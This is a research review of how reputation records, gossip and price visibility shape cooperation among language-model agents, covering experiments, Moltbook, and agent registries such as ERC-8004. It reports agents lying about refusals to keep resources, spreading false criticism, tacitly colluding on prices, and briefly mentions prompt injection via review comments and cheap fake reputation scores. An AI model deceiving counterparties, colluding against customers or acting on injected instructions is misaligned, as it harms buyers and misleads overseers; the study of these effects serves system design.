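Gossip increased helping in every model, usually from zero. DeepSeek-V3.1 in thinking mode and o4-mini followed the theory almost exactly, helping when gossip gave them a reason to and refusing when the game had a known last round. DeepSeek never helped when the discount factor was 0.1, below this game's threshold of 0.2, but helped 80 percent of the time when it was 0.5. In its written reasoning, DeepSeek compared the unit it would save today with the donations it would lose later.

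GPT-4o mini helped only 36 percent of the time without gossip, but nearly all the time with it, even when the last round was known or the discount factor was 0.1. Its high score with gossip is therefore poor evidence that it understood the value of a reputation. An agent that exploits others could probably do well against it.

Results varied more in other games. When both players in a pair acted at once, as in a prisoner's dilemma, gossip raised cooperation to 100 percent for DeepSeek in thinking mode but only to 17 percent for Llama 4 and 23 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In an investment game, Kimi K2 invested nothing with or without gossip.

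The system also worked in a small market with six sellers and six buyers. A seller could save 1 unit on each product by lowering its quality. Buyers preferred an expensive customised product if the quality was high and a cheap standard one if it was low. Among DeepSeek agents in thinking mode, public reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11 to 99 percent and the share of customised purchases from 8 to 95 percent. Among GPT-4o mini agents, reviews raised the share of high-quality products only from 0 to 13 percent, and buyers bought no customised products.

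Some of these results depend on details of the prompt. Removing the reflection step cut helping by Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B from around 70 percent to zero, but raised helping by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 60 to 98 percent. Averages over five runs of a 36-round game can also hide a lot of instability, and the standard errors for Gemini and Qwen were above 20 percentage points.

### Liars and persistent defectors

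Zhu and colleagues tested three kinds of abuse. First, they added an agent that always refused to help and never sent messages. The others helped it less and less as negative reports accumulated.

Next, they added two attackers who always refused, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers. Agents could compare the log with their own experience, which helped them discount the false reports. But an experiment with nine agents and 36 encounters can't simulate how an operator with hundreds of accounts could bury honest reports.

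The third test let donors publish their own account of what they had done, alongside the recipient's report.

| Model | Helped, recipient reports only | Helped, donors report too | Donors' reports that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% |
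| Kimi K2 | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% | 36% |

Zhu and colleagues interpret this as robustness because most models still cooperated, but the table also shows that self-reporting seriously reduced cooperation in three of the eight. Llama 4's reports were true as often as it helped, as we would expect if it nearly always claimed to have helped. One Qwen agent reasoned that conflicting reports would leave later agents uncertain, so it could refuse, lie about it and keep the unit. The recipients' reports were still available, but adding a second, less reliable source seems to have made some models think they could get away with refusing.

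### Whether one bit is enough

The detailed wording of the messages may matter less than it seems. When all agents knew that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning, four models did as well with these signals as with full gossip, or slightly better. Qwen, Llama, Kimi and Gemini did worse, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that binary signals can't fully replace gossip. The evidence for this is weak, because the figures are so uncertain that all four gaps could easily be chance. The largest gap is Qwen's fall from 69 to 36 percent.

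Removing the agreed meaning had a much larger effect. o4-mini fell from 99 to 20 percent, Llama 4 from 81 to 10 and Kimi K2 from 56 to 3. The channel still carried one bit per encounter, but donors couldn't count on others to read a 1 as praise. One o4-mini donor refused because it saw no credible future benefit from a signal that nobody had defined. This matches the theory, in which records help only if agents expect others to reward good ones. Ordinary language may be useful mainly because words like "generous" and "exploit" have meanings already shared across models.

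### Language models as judges

A reputation system that relies on reports also depends on how agents judge what they see. Agents in these experiments were often lenient. In the two-way game, reasoning models used a negative tone for 42.6 percent of the defections they saw, and chat models for 38.2 percent. The rest drew neutral comments or praise. In the donation game, reasoning models mostly criticised refusals, while chat models mostly stayed neutral.

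Some reports were false, even though the recipient gained nothing by lying. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused, and Qwen3-235B condemned a donor for defecting when the donor had helped. The second kind of mistake is more damaging because it punishes the behaviour the system is supposed to encourage.

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) found a similar leaning towards praise in *Beyond the Tragedy of the Commons*, where agents preferred to share positive gossip. In their system, RepuNet, agents update reputation scores after direct encounters and gossip, then decide whom to stay connected to. Cooperation survived despite the preference for positive gossip, and exploitative agents ended up isolated. Being able to leave probably helped, because an agent can drop a bad partner without refusing it help and damaging its own record. Zhu and colleagues object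 that RepuNet starts with some altruistic agents, so it doesn't show that purely selfish agents would come to cooperate on their own.

In *How Large Language Models Judge and Influence Human Cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to judge people who helped or refused to help others, rather than to play themselves. The models agreed closely when the recipient had a good reputation. They disagreed about people who helped someone with a bad reputation, and individual models were sometimes inconsistent. Social norms also differ on this point, since stern judging condemns such help and simple standing doesn't. Pires and colleagues then simulated populations that followed each model's judgements, and the differences between models substantially changed how much cooperation survived.

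Leniency is only part of the problem. In a population that mixes models, agents could see the same act, judge it by different norms and disagree about who deserves help. In theory, disagreements like this multiply as agents act on them. Publishing a single model's judgement would avoid the disagreement but impose that model's norm on every agent.

### Why gossip outperformed raw records

Cooperation averaged 86 percent with gossip in the main experiment of Zhu and colleagues, compared with 41 percent with first-order records in the prisoner's dilemma of *CoopEval*. Higher stakes in the gossip experiment may explain the difference. The benefit there was 5, the cost 1 and the discount factor 0.99, so an agent that refuses once and never receives help again saves 1 unit and loses about 200. In *CoopEval*, a player that cheats once and faces defection from then on gains 1 point and loses about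 4.

The runs with a lower discount factor are a fairer comparison with *CoopEval*. At 0.5, a donor that refuses saves 1 unit and loses 3, so the temptation to refuse is slightly stronger than in *CoopEval*. Cooperation with gossip still averaged 66 percent across the eight models, so stakes don't seem to explain the whole gap.

The experiments differ in several other ways:

- The gossip experiments used groups of one model, whose members probably read messages alike, while *CoopEval* mixed different models.
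- Agents with gossip could read the full log. Those with records saw three rounds.
- The gossip prompts told agents to be far-sighted and explained how to reason about equilibria. (Leaving out the explanation lowered cooperation for some models and raised it for others.)
- Gossip praised or blamed an action, while the records listed neutral labels and points.

The last difference is the most interesting because the tests with binary signals show that agreeing on a signal's meaning can matter a lot. Signals without an agreed meaning led to 43 percent cooperation, close to the 41 percent in *CoopEval*. However, the similarity may be a coincidence, and agents in *CoopEval* could at least work out from the payoffs which action was cooperative.

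No study has given the same agents both gossip and raw records, so the existing designs can't settle the question. The theory of Zhu and colleagues includes a game in which everyone sees every action, but they didn't test it in their experiments. Adding that condition would take little work. One version could list each donor's actions under neutral labels, and another could add a sentence saying that the community regards donating as good and refusing a donor in good standing as bad. If the added sentence closed most of the gap between records and gossip, designers could keep factual logs and publish a shared rule for reading them. If it didn't, other agents' opinions would have an effect that a list of facts can't reproduce.

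## Agents that watch each other in markets and on open platforms

When sellers cooperate by keeping prices high, as in the oligopoly games, their customers pay more. Economists call this tacit collusion if the sellers have no agreement. Visibility that helps agents sustain a public good could therefore also help companies' pricing agents overcharge customers.

### How visible prices help sellers

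Suppose two firms split 100 orders a month evenly and earn 40 on each order, so each firm makes 2,000. One of them offers a discount of 10 and wins 80 of the orders, which earns it 80 × 30 = 2,400, or 400 more than before. If the other firm can see the discount, it can match it the next month. Each firm then fills 50 orders at a margin of 30 and earns 1,500. That is 500 less than the discounter made in a month at the old price, so one month of matching loses it more than the 400 it gained.

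If discounts are secret, the second firm knows only that it received 20 orders instead of 50, which could also mean business is slow. If the firm takes six months to be sure, the discounter has gained 2,400 by then, and the second firm needs five months of matching the discount to wipe out that gain. Secrecy also causes mistaken retaliation, because a firm that loses orders in a slow month may suspect its rival.

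Visible prices can also increase competition. Buyers can use them to shop around, and sellers can use them to undercut each other precisely or, as in cartel theory, to choose the best time to cheat on an agreement.

### Concrete prices in Denmark

Danish concrete firms had long posted list prices and then given individual customers large, confidential discounts. In October 1993 the Danish competition authority decided to publish what customers of 18 plants in three regions actually paid for two grades of ready-mixed concrete, expecting this to affect buyers more than sellers. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) reports that average prices rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2 percent.

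The clearest evidence comes from four plants in and around Aarhus. The authority released its first figures on 8 April 1994, and between April and July these plants' prices rose by 20 to 25 percent. Their prices had differed from the average by up to 30 percent, but by the end of the data they were within about 2 to 4 percent of it, and the largest discounts had disappeared.

Albaek and colleagues considered three other explanations.

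| Other explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Demand recovered | Concrete output rose by almost 20% in 1994, but stayed below its 1991 level |
| Plants ran out of capacity | In 1987, with output over 50% higher than in 1994, firms used about 41% of production capacity and 62% of delivery capacity |
| Costs rose | Wages and energy prices barely changed, and cement became cheaper |

The recovery in demand is the hardest explanation to dismiss, because it began at about the same time as publication. But it doesn't easily explain why prices jumped in one quarter and then converged. Prices also rose less in Copenhagen, where the published figures covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were too far apart to compete much.

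The study includes no prices from before 1994 or from regions where the authority published nothing, so it can't rule out a coincidence. The authority stopped publishing in 1996, after noting that the gap between actual and list prices had narrowed only because actual prices rose.

The firms' trade association probably could not have provided the same service because, as Albaek and colleagues point out, a firm that gives secret discounts also has a reason to misreport its prices. The authority collected real invoices, which made the information reliable enough for competitors to act on.

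### Pricing agents that see their rivals

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran the first well-known experiment with language model pricing agents. Two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. After each period, each agent saw both prices and its own firm's sales and profit. The researchers instructed the agents to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was also a program.

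The agents quickly settled on prices well above the competitive price, the price at which neither firm could raise its current profit by changing only its own price. With one version of the instructions, they earned close to monopoly profits. When the researchers replaced an agent's reasoning with text about avoiding price wars, the agent set higher prices. Fish and colleagues later found similar results with GPT-5.2. But every agent saw every price, so their experiment can't show how much visibility mattered.

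In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the access that agents based on DeepSeek-R1 had to competitors' past prices. Two patient agents charged 22 percent more than the competitive price when they had equal access, but only 7 percent more when one had less access than the other. In theory, a seller that can't detect price cuts can't credibly threaten to punish them. Some of the drop could also come from the mismatch between the agents, since pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one lowered the premium to 10 percent without changing what either could see.

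Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. In their baseline, two copies of Gemini 3 Flash sold similar but not identical products. Each period, the agents read a record of up to 100 past periods, including the rival's prices, before setting a price. They charged about as much as a monopolist would.

Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the amount by which agents' prices exceeded the competitive price. Replacing the list of past periods with summary statistics had a similar effect, and doing both lowered prices further. Shortening the list did not lower prices, so the agents seem to have relied on seeing individual recent moves rather than on a long history. When agents saw full lists and the rival's prices, they discussed the rival in at least 96 percent of their notes, for example how to avoid a price war,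 compared with at most 6 percent when they saw summaries and the rival's prices were hidden. Bichler and colleagues ran each version five times, and results varied widely between runs, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

Hiding prices was less effective when the sellers' agents had different set-ups, with one reading the full list of periods and the other reading a summary. In these markets, the product cost 0.10 to make, buyers would pay up to 0.36, and the cheapest seller got all the sales.

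| Change in what sellers can see | Price before | Price after | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keppo and colleagues: one of two agents has less access to past prices | 22% above competitive | 7% above competitive | – |
| Bichler and colleagues: neither of two identical agents sees the other's price | About the monopoly price | Roughly halfway down to competitive | 5 |
| Bichler and colleagues: one of two different agents no longer sees the other's price | 0.36 | 0.26 | 1 |

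In the last case, competitive prices would have been at most about 0.13, so 0.26 was still very profitable. The agent that couldn't see its rival's price kept making sales as it raised its own price, and so learned the rival was often charging more. Sellers can therefore sometimes coordinate through their own sales figures without seeing a competitor's price.

Visible prices can also make competition fiercer. Bichler and colleagues paired a Gemini agent with a conventional pricing algorithm that set its price just below the agent's. The algorithm earned 71 percent of the two firms' combined profit. After about 200 periods, the Gemini agent stopped trying to keep prices high, and both prices fell to about 0.19. When two conventional algorithms competed, they reached competitive prices within 10,000 periods if both used the rival's price, but typically took about 600,000 if they learned only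 from their own profits. Seeing a rival's price can therefore lead to higher or lower prices, depending on whether sellers use that information to avoid price cuts or to undercut each other.

### Whether agents punish price cuts

High prices alone don't show that agents are reciprocating. An agent might add a fixed markup to its costs and ignore its rival. To test for this, Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a market while it was running, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price by, for example, 10 percent, and compared the rival's next price in the two markets.

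A rival's response is the share of a price cut that it matches, with 1 meaning the whole cut. Even a seller that cares only about its current profit would match part of a cut, with a response of about 0.29 to 0.44, so only a larger response suggests punishment. Of nine agents that the researchers prompted but did not train, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished price cuts, with a response of 1.01. However, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, so willingness to retaliate was not enough to keep prices high.

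Several other models wrote about price wars or retaliation but did not retaliate. Tran and Yu also showed that an agent with no goal beyond the current period produced one of the statistical patterns that Fish and colleagues had interpreted as reward and punishment. Prices that move together are therefore weak evidence of punishment.

Training experiments with a small Qwen3 model show that different strategies can produce the same prices. One version trained against a tit-for-tat rival and learned to keep its price high. Another trained against a rival that often undercut it and learned to match the cuts. When Tran and Yu paired each version with a copy of itself, both pairings could earn about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In the first pairing, either seller could have gained by cutting its price, because the other never responded. In the second, matching made a 10 percent cut unprofitable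 in four of nine training runs.

A language model can easily match a rival's last price because that price is already in its prompt. A price war would have deterred the undercutting rival, but it required a price that was not in the prompt. No language model learned to start a price war unless the researchers forced price wars into its training. The information in a model's prompt may therefore affect which punishments it discovers, as well as when it uses them.

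The distinction also matters if prices become secret. An agent that matches its rival's price cuts can no longer do so directly, while an agent with a fixed markup will charge the same as before. The results of Bichler and colleagues suggest that Gemini 3 Flash used its rival's prices. But the researchers did not force any price cuts, so it is unclear whether the model would have punished one.

### Replies and reputation on Moltbook

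Outside experiments, the largest body of evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, modelled on the discussion site Reddit. Agents see a feed of posts and can comment, vote and follow each other. Votes feed into each account's "karma", a public score much like an image score.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from more than 120,000 agents over 40 days in early 2026. They found that 3.3 percent of links between agents were mutual, meaning that each agent had responded to the other, compared with 22 to 60 percent on human platforms. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) reports a much higher share, 19.7 percent, in an early network of 5,981 agents. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) finds fewer mutual links in the network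 than in randomised versions of it.

The two percentages may differ partly because Zerhoudi and colleagues could retrieve only some of the comments deep in long threads, where back-and-forth exchanges are most likely. Their data also include many agents that were active only briefly. Both figures are still below the usual human range.

These low figures are poor evidence about how agents reciprocate, because replying to a comment takes little effort and ignoring one does not exploit anybody. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the agents kept no memory between sessions, so they could not remember who had helped them. Until March, the checklist they followed did not include looking for replies to their own posts. A new version made this the first priority, but the share of threads in which the original poster took part stayed at about 13 percent. The researchers had only four days of data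 after the change.

The evidence on reputation is contradictory. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.43 between karma and follower count, and interprets karma as a sign of trust. Zerhoudi and colleagues find a correlation of 0.001. A few extreme accounts may explain some of this gap, since the account with the most karma had 235,000 points but only four posts. Even the higher figure doesn't show that agents follow others because of their karma. Posts near the top of the feed could attract both votes and followers.

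Karma also did little to identify bad behaviour. Agents gave only 1,084 downvotes to 6.7 million comments. The ten accounts that posted the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received about 80,000 upvotes and 218 downvotes. An agent that used karma to decide whom to trust would therefore have had little protection from these accounts.

### How much people steer the agents

Moltbook agents typically download a checklist from the platform every 30 minutes and carry it out. When the platform limited what new agents could do, their first-day activity fell by 88 percent. When it told agents not to post just because time had passed, posts fell by almost half.

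Following and voting depend on instructions too. For much of the period, the platform told agents to follow others only rarely. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the researchers instructed their own agents to follow any agent whose content they had upvoted several times. An observer who didn't know about this instruction might interpret those follows as growing trust.

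Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents ignored general encouragement to vote until voting became a step on the checklist. Their data support this only weakly. After the change, the share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4 to 4.8 percent, while the share of posts with upvotes fell slightly.

It is also unclear who the participants are. Owners verify accounts by email and a post on X, which doesn't prevent one person from running several agents, so two agents that appear to reciprocate could belong to the same owner. The busiest long-lasting account performed nearly 59,000 actions, typically about a hundredth of a second apart. That is far too fast for a language model to read a post and decide how to respond, so a simple script probably performed most of them.

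### Agents that trade for real owners

Some companies already let language models influence real prices. Keppo and colleagues mention Anthropic's Project Vend, which put Claude in charge of prices in a small shop, and Delta Air Lines' announcement that it was using generative AI to set some domestic fares. They consider these uses too recent to have produced much public data.

Keppo and colleagues cite a field study of older pricing software by Assad and colleagues, in which algorithmic pricing raised profit margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. This fits the idea that the algorithms respond to each other, but it doesn't show how much of the effect depends on seeing rivals' prices. For language model agents, researchers would also need to know which prices the model chose and which ones staff changed.

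Research on what agents see in their feeds is at an equally early stage. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports no known earlier studies of AI agents as readers of recommended content. On Moltbook, changes to the checklist reached agents across the platform and often came with other changes, so comparing behaviour before and after can't isolate the effect of visibility.

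Platforms could get better evidence by randomly varying what agents see. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe such an experiment on a human platform, in which a single upvote made further upvotes 32 percent more likely. Moltbook could hide karma from half of its agents and compare whom the two halves follow. It would have to randomize by owner rather than by account, since agents with the same owner may share instructions and information.

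## Lessons for systems that make agents' actions visible

Developers are already building systems that let one firm's agent look up another firm's agent. These systems combine identifiers that show which agent acted, logs of what agents did, and registries where others can read about the agents. The experiments give some guidance on what to show, though most of it is weaker than a designer would like.

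### Identifiers, logs and protocols

Chan and colleagues describe three functions for this infrastructure. It can attribute actions to particular agents and their users, shape how agents deal with each other (for example by enforcing commitments), and help people respond to harm through incident reports and rollbacks. Attribution starts with identity binding, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent. The link can stay private. An intermediary could hold the owner's name and disclose it only for legal action, or confirm only that a real person is responsible.

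Many agents don't have an identity of their own yet. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, warns that when an agent logs in with a person's credentials, every audit log records the agent's actions as that person's. If the agent does something unauthorised, investigators can't tell which of the two was responsible.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on standards for agent identity. In February 2026 it released a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In August, NIST wrote that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the identity of whoever operates them. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management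 Systems* (2026) continued the series in October. These documents are a draft and blog posts, not a finished standard that operators can adopt.

The main agent protocols specify how agents communicate but don't help an agent decide whom to trust, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol lets agents find each other, exchange messages and track tasks.

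### ERC-8004

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes adding that trust through registries on the public blockchain Ethereum, a shared ledger that no single operator can rewrite. The registries went live there in January 2026 and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. Xiong and colleagues collected all the activity on these chains up to 13 May.

| Registry | What it holds | Activity by 13 May 2026 |
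|---|---|---|
| Identity | A token for each agent, with a link to a file describing its services | 173,473 registrations |
| Reputation | Scores from clients, with two free-form labels and an optional link to evidence | 155,300 scores |
| Validation | Results of independent checks, for example from someone who repeated the task | None found |

The number of registered agents greatly overstates how many are in use. Only 3 percent of registered agents on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

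A client's score gives the client's opinion of an agent without showing what the agent did or how the client behaved, so it is a first-order record of judgements instead of actions. In the original draft, an agent authorised a client to leave feedback when it accepted the client's task. The version in use lets any account score an agent, except accounts belonging to the agent's owner or operator. The earlier rule would have tied each score to a task, although an agent could still have accepted fake tasks from its owner's other accounts.

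### Whether to show peers anything

In a shared pool, an agent that sees free riding can respond only by giving less, which also hurts the agents that contributed. If free riding is already common, making it visible can therefore spread it. The evidence is mixed. Naming contributors more than halved giving in Ilami and Heydari's experiment but stopped a decline in Hu and colleagues' less reliable one. Both teams filled each group with copies of one model, but most operators will have a mixture of models.

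The operator of a shared pool often can't hide contributions completely, because an agent that knows the rules can work out the group's total from its own earnings. If the return per token is 0.5 and an agent that kept 10 tokens ends the round with 50, the group must have contributed 80. So the operator usually has to choose between showing only the total and showing what each agent gave. If many agents are free-riding, showing only the total is the safer default until the operator has improved the incentives, for instance by raising the return per token.

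The case for records is much stronger when agents deal in pairs, since an agent can refuse a known cheat without hurting anyone else.

### Names or averages

An agent can treat cheaters and cooperators differently only if it can tell them apart. Experiments with people suggest that showing who did what raises cooperation a little, while showing only group totals or anonymous actions has no clear effect. It is unclear whether the same holds for language model agents, because results from experiments with shared pools conflict.

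An operator could also show an agent only its next partner's record. In theory, a short record of the next partner can sustain cooperation even in an infinite population. Showing one record also reveals less than a public list. Someone could still assemble the list by requesting records one at a time, so the operator might release a record only after both agents have agreed to negotiate.

### Actions or earnings

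Operators should hide peers' earnings from agents unless they have a specific reason to show them. Among people, seeing individual earnings lowered contributions. The evidence on agents is weaker, because Yadav and colleagues removed other information along with everyone's revenue. Still, hiding earnings is easy, and an agent rarely needs to know what a seller earned to judge whether it delivered.

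ERC-8004's reputation registry already mixes the two kinds of information. On Base, 730 of the 764 scores above 100 recorded revenue. Publishing revenue does have the advantage of showing that other clients have trusted an agent with real money. A count of completed, paid jobs would show much the same without drawing as much attention to who earns the most.

### Short records or long ones

Theory and experiments with people favour higher-order records, which can show that a refusal to cooperate was justified. In *CoopEval*, however, models cooperated less on average when given such records than when given first-order ones, perhaps because the histories were hard to read.

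A registry could store the full history of dealings, check whether each refusal was justified, and show agents only a few recent dealings with short notes, such as "refused a partner that had not paid for its last two orders". Agents would then not have to interpret the full history themselves. Nobody appears to have tested such notes on language model agents.

Short records also let an agent cheat, behave well for a few rounds and look clean again. To prevent this, the registry could add one line showing whether the agent has cheated in the past year. In Bhaskar and Thomas's lending model, a summary of this kind deterred defaults better than a dated list.

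Records should also distinguish between types of work. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, imagine a client who needs a security audit. One candidate has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92 percent success rate in automated tests. The other has completed far fewer jobs, but they include 30 security audits, and expert reviewers approved 85 percent of those. A single overall score would favour the debugging specialist, although the auditor is the better choice. Chishti and colleagues propose a separate record for each type of task, which would also show how rigorously the work was checked. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, add that a single score lets an agent earn a good reputation in one field and exploit it in another. However, each separate record covers fewer jobs, and every agent starts as a newcomer in each new field.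 *AgentReputation* is a proposal without experiments, so it can't show how large these effects are.

### Facts or opinions

Agents cooperated much more with gossip than with *CoopEval*'s plain records, but the experiments differ in too many ways to conclude much from the gap. The gossip study's results with one-bit signals are a better guide for design, because those signals worked far better when agents had agreed on what each one meant.

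ERC-8004's scores lack an agreed meaning. On Ethereum, clients used the label "review" for both 0-to-5 and 0-to-100 scales, so a score of 5 could be the best possible or close to the worst. Xiong and colleagues recommend a public list that fixes each label's unit, range and direction (whether higher is better).

Written comments are easier to interpret than unlabelled numbers, but they put text from one agent into another agent's prompt. A hostile reviewer could hide instructions in a comment. This attack is called prompt injection, and NIST asked the public about it in its notice about the concept paper (2026). Agents also misreport what happened, and letting donors publish their own accounts sharply reduced cooperation in three of eight models.

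It seems safer to log actions automatically, publish one rule for interpreting them, and accept comments only from agents that took part in the transaction. But a shared rule imposes one idea of fairness on everyone, and an automatic log misses what software can't measure, such as the quality of a market report.

### Contracts and sanctions beside records

Records alone are unlikely to be enough when a lot of money is at stake. *CoopEval* is the best available comparison between records and stronger mechanisms because it mixed different models. Contracts and mediators both scored more than twice as high as records in it. Elected managers who could punish and reward also worked well in a much smaller experiment by Seyedin and colleagues.

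Enforcement in *CoopEval* was automatic and free of error, but in a real market someone has to decide whether the work was good enough to deserve payment. Under ERC-8183, another proposed Ethereum standard, the client's money stays in escrow until an evaluator releases the payment or refunds it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) describes the standard as one of the channels through which a good reputation can bring an agent more business.

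Escrow makes the outcome depend on the evaluator, who could be working with the provider. Chishti and colleagues suggest assigning evaluators at random and having several check the most important jobs. Records remain useful for choosing evaluators, and for jobs so small that escrow would cost more than a cheat could take.

### What peers see and what overseers see

An operator can hide information from agents without hiding it from auditors. Agents may give less after seeing peers' contributions or earnings because they imitate, retaliate or compete, but an auditor who reads the same data isn't playing the game. So the findings on peer visibility don't weaken the case for complete logs. The table shows one reasonable starting point for agents with different owners.

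| Information | Other agents | Overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Group totals | Yes | Yes |
| One agent's past dealings | Only for a prospective partner | Yes |
| Individual earnings | No | Yes |
| Details of rivals' individual sales | No | Yes |
| The owner's legal identity | Only that a verified owner exists | Yes, with a legal reason |
| Changes of model or instructions | The date of each change | Full details |

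Overseers need a log that connects an action to a person. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST's project would examine how to trace an action to the agent that performed it, and then to the human who gave the agent permission.

Anyone can read a public blockchain, so it is difficult to use one to show overseers more than peers can see. An operator can restrict access to an ordinary log, but the operator can also delete entries. Chishti and colleagues propose keeping the detailed evidence elsewhere and putting only a digital fingerprint of it on a blockchain, which would let auditors detect later changes. The fingerprint wouldn't help them find actions that the operator never logged.

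Detailed logs also reveal an owner's suppliers, prices and plans. A zero-knowledge proof lets an agent prove a claim about its record, such as "no unpaid orders this year", without revealing the record. Chishti and colleagues note that these proofs need extra computing power, and that adding random noise to protect privacy weakens the evidence.

Competing sellers are a special case because their cooperation can harm customers. In Denmark, for example, concrete prices rose after the government published what buyers paid. A marketplace can show buyers current offers without showing sellers each other's individual deals. Pricing agents can sometimes still coordinate through their own sales figures, so overseers need the full data to look for collusion.

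### Why records need lasting identities

A bad record deters cheating only if the cheat can't easily replace it. Gatta and colleagues model agents whose reputation brings in business, building on Friedman and Resnick's 2001 work on cheap pseudonyms. A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how the incentive works.

Suppose an established agent handles $1,000 of clients' money a month and charges 10 percent, so it earns $100 a month if it is honest. It could instead keep $600 of one month's money. A payment next month is worth 0.9 times the same payment now, so continued honest work is worth $100 / (1 − 0.9) = $1,000. If an agent that cheats can never return, cheating earns it only $600, so it does better by staying honest.

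Now let the agent register under a new name for $1. Clients avoid new agents for two months and then treat them like any other. The agent cheats, waits two months and has its honest business back in the month after that, so cheating once is worth

600 − 1 + 0.9³ × 1,000 ≈ $1,328

It can also cheat again as soon as clients trust its new name. Cheating every third month is worth about $2,210, more than twice as much as honesty.

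| Rule | Staying honest | Cheating once | Starting as an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats can never return; newcomers wait 2 months | $1,000 | $600 | about $810 |
| Anyone can re-register; newcomers wait 2 months | $1,000 | $1,328 | about $810 |
| Anyone can re-register; newcomers wait 8 months | $1,000 | $986 | about $430 |
| As in the second row, but cheats lose a $330 deposit | $1,000 | $998 | about $810, minus the cost of the deposit |

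A long wait deters cheating, but it also cuts what an honest newcomer can expect by almost half. A deposit hurts newcomers less, although Gatta and colleagues point out that tying up the money makes honest work less profitable. In this example, a deposit of $499 would remove the gain from cheating even for an agent that cared only about the current month.

The deposit also has to grow with the agent's business. A better reputation attracts more money from clients, which increases both what the agent would lose by cheating and what it could steal. An agent with an excellent record can therefore be riskier to trust with a large sum than its record suggests.

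Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, argues instead that agents should issue their own identities without a human sponsor. Since nobody can fine or imprison an agent, Xu wants signed records of misbehaviour to serve as the punishment. But those records follow an agent only as long as it keeps the same identity. Xu also suggests that agents could pledge their reputation as collateral, but this would deter little misbehaviour if they could easily rebuild that reputation.

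Open registration has advantages, because newcomers don't need permission and no central office holds a list of who owns which agent. An intermediary of the kind Chan and colleagues describe could preserve some of these advantages by verifying each owner and issuing them a single pseudonym for each market. Other participants wouldn't learn who the owner was, but a cheat couldn't return to that market under a new name.

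Even under a lasting name, an agent's record can become unreliable if the agent behind it changes. In the online *ERC-8004* discussion, one developer objected that the standard doesn't make the underlying language model part of an agent's identity. An owner could build a good record with one model and then switch to another. Changing the prompt can also alter behavior. Adding one sentence made Qwen3-8B cooperate noticeably more with generous partners. ERC-8004 identities are also transferable tokens, so an agent's record can pass to a new owner.

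Zhang and colleagues propose verifiable links between an agent's code, its blockchain identity and the user responsible for it. Wiping an agent's record after every change would discourage owners from making useful updates. A registry could instead show when the model, instructions or owner changed and give older entries less weight.

### False feedback

The two-month wait in the example assumes that a new agent has to earn its reputation. In ERC-8004, an agent can buy a reputation, because anyone can submit a score by paying a network fee. Xiong and colleagues put the typical fee at 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base.

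The registry's built-in summary is a plain average with almost no limit on individual scores. If an agent has *n* scores averaging *m*, an attacker can move the average to any target *t* with one more score of

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 scores averaging 99.9. A single score of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Limiting scores to a range of 0 to 100 would block this attack, but an attacker could still submit many perfect scores. If an agent has four scores averaging 80, four more scores of 100 would raise its average to 90, and submitting them costs about one cent on Base.

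On each chain, at least 98.7 percent of scores came without evidence of a payment or a task. To find coordinated reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced who first funded each reviewer's account and flagged reviewers who shared a funder.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no scores left after removing theirs | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

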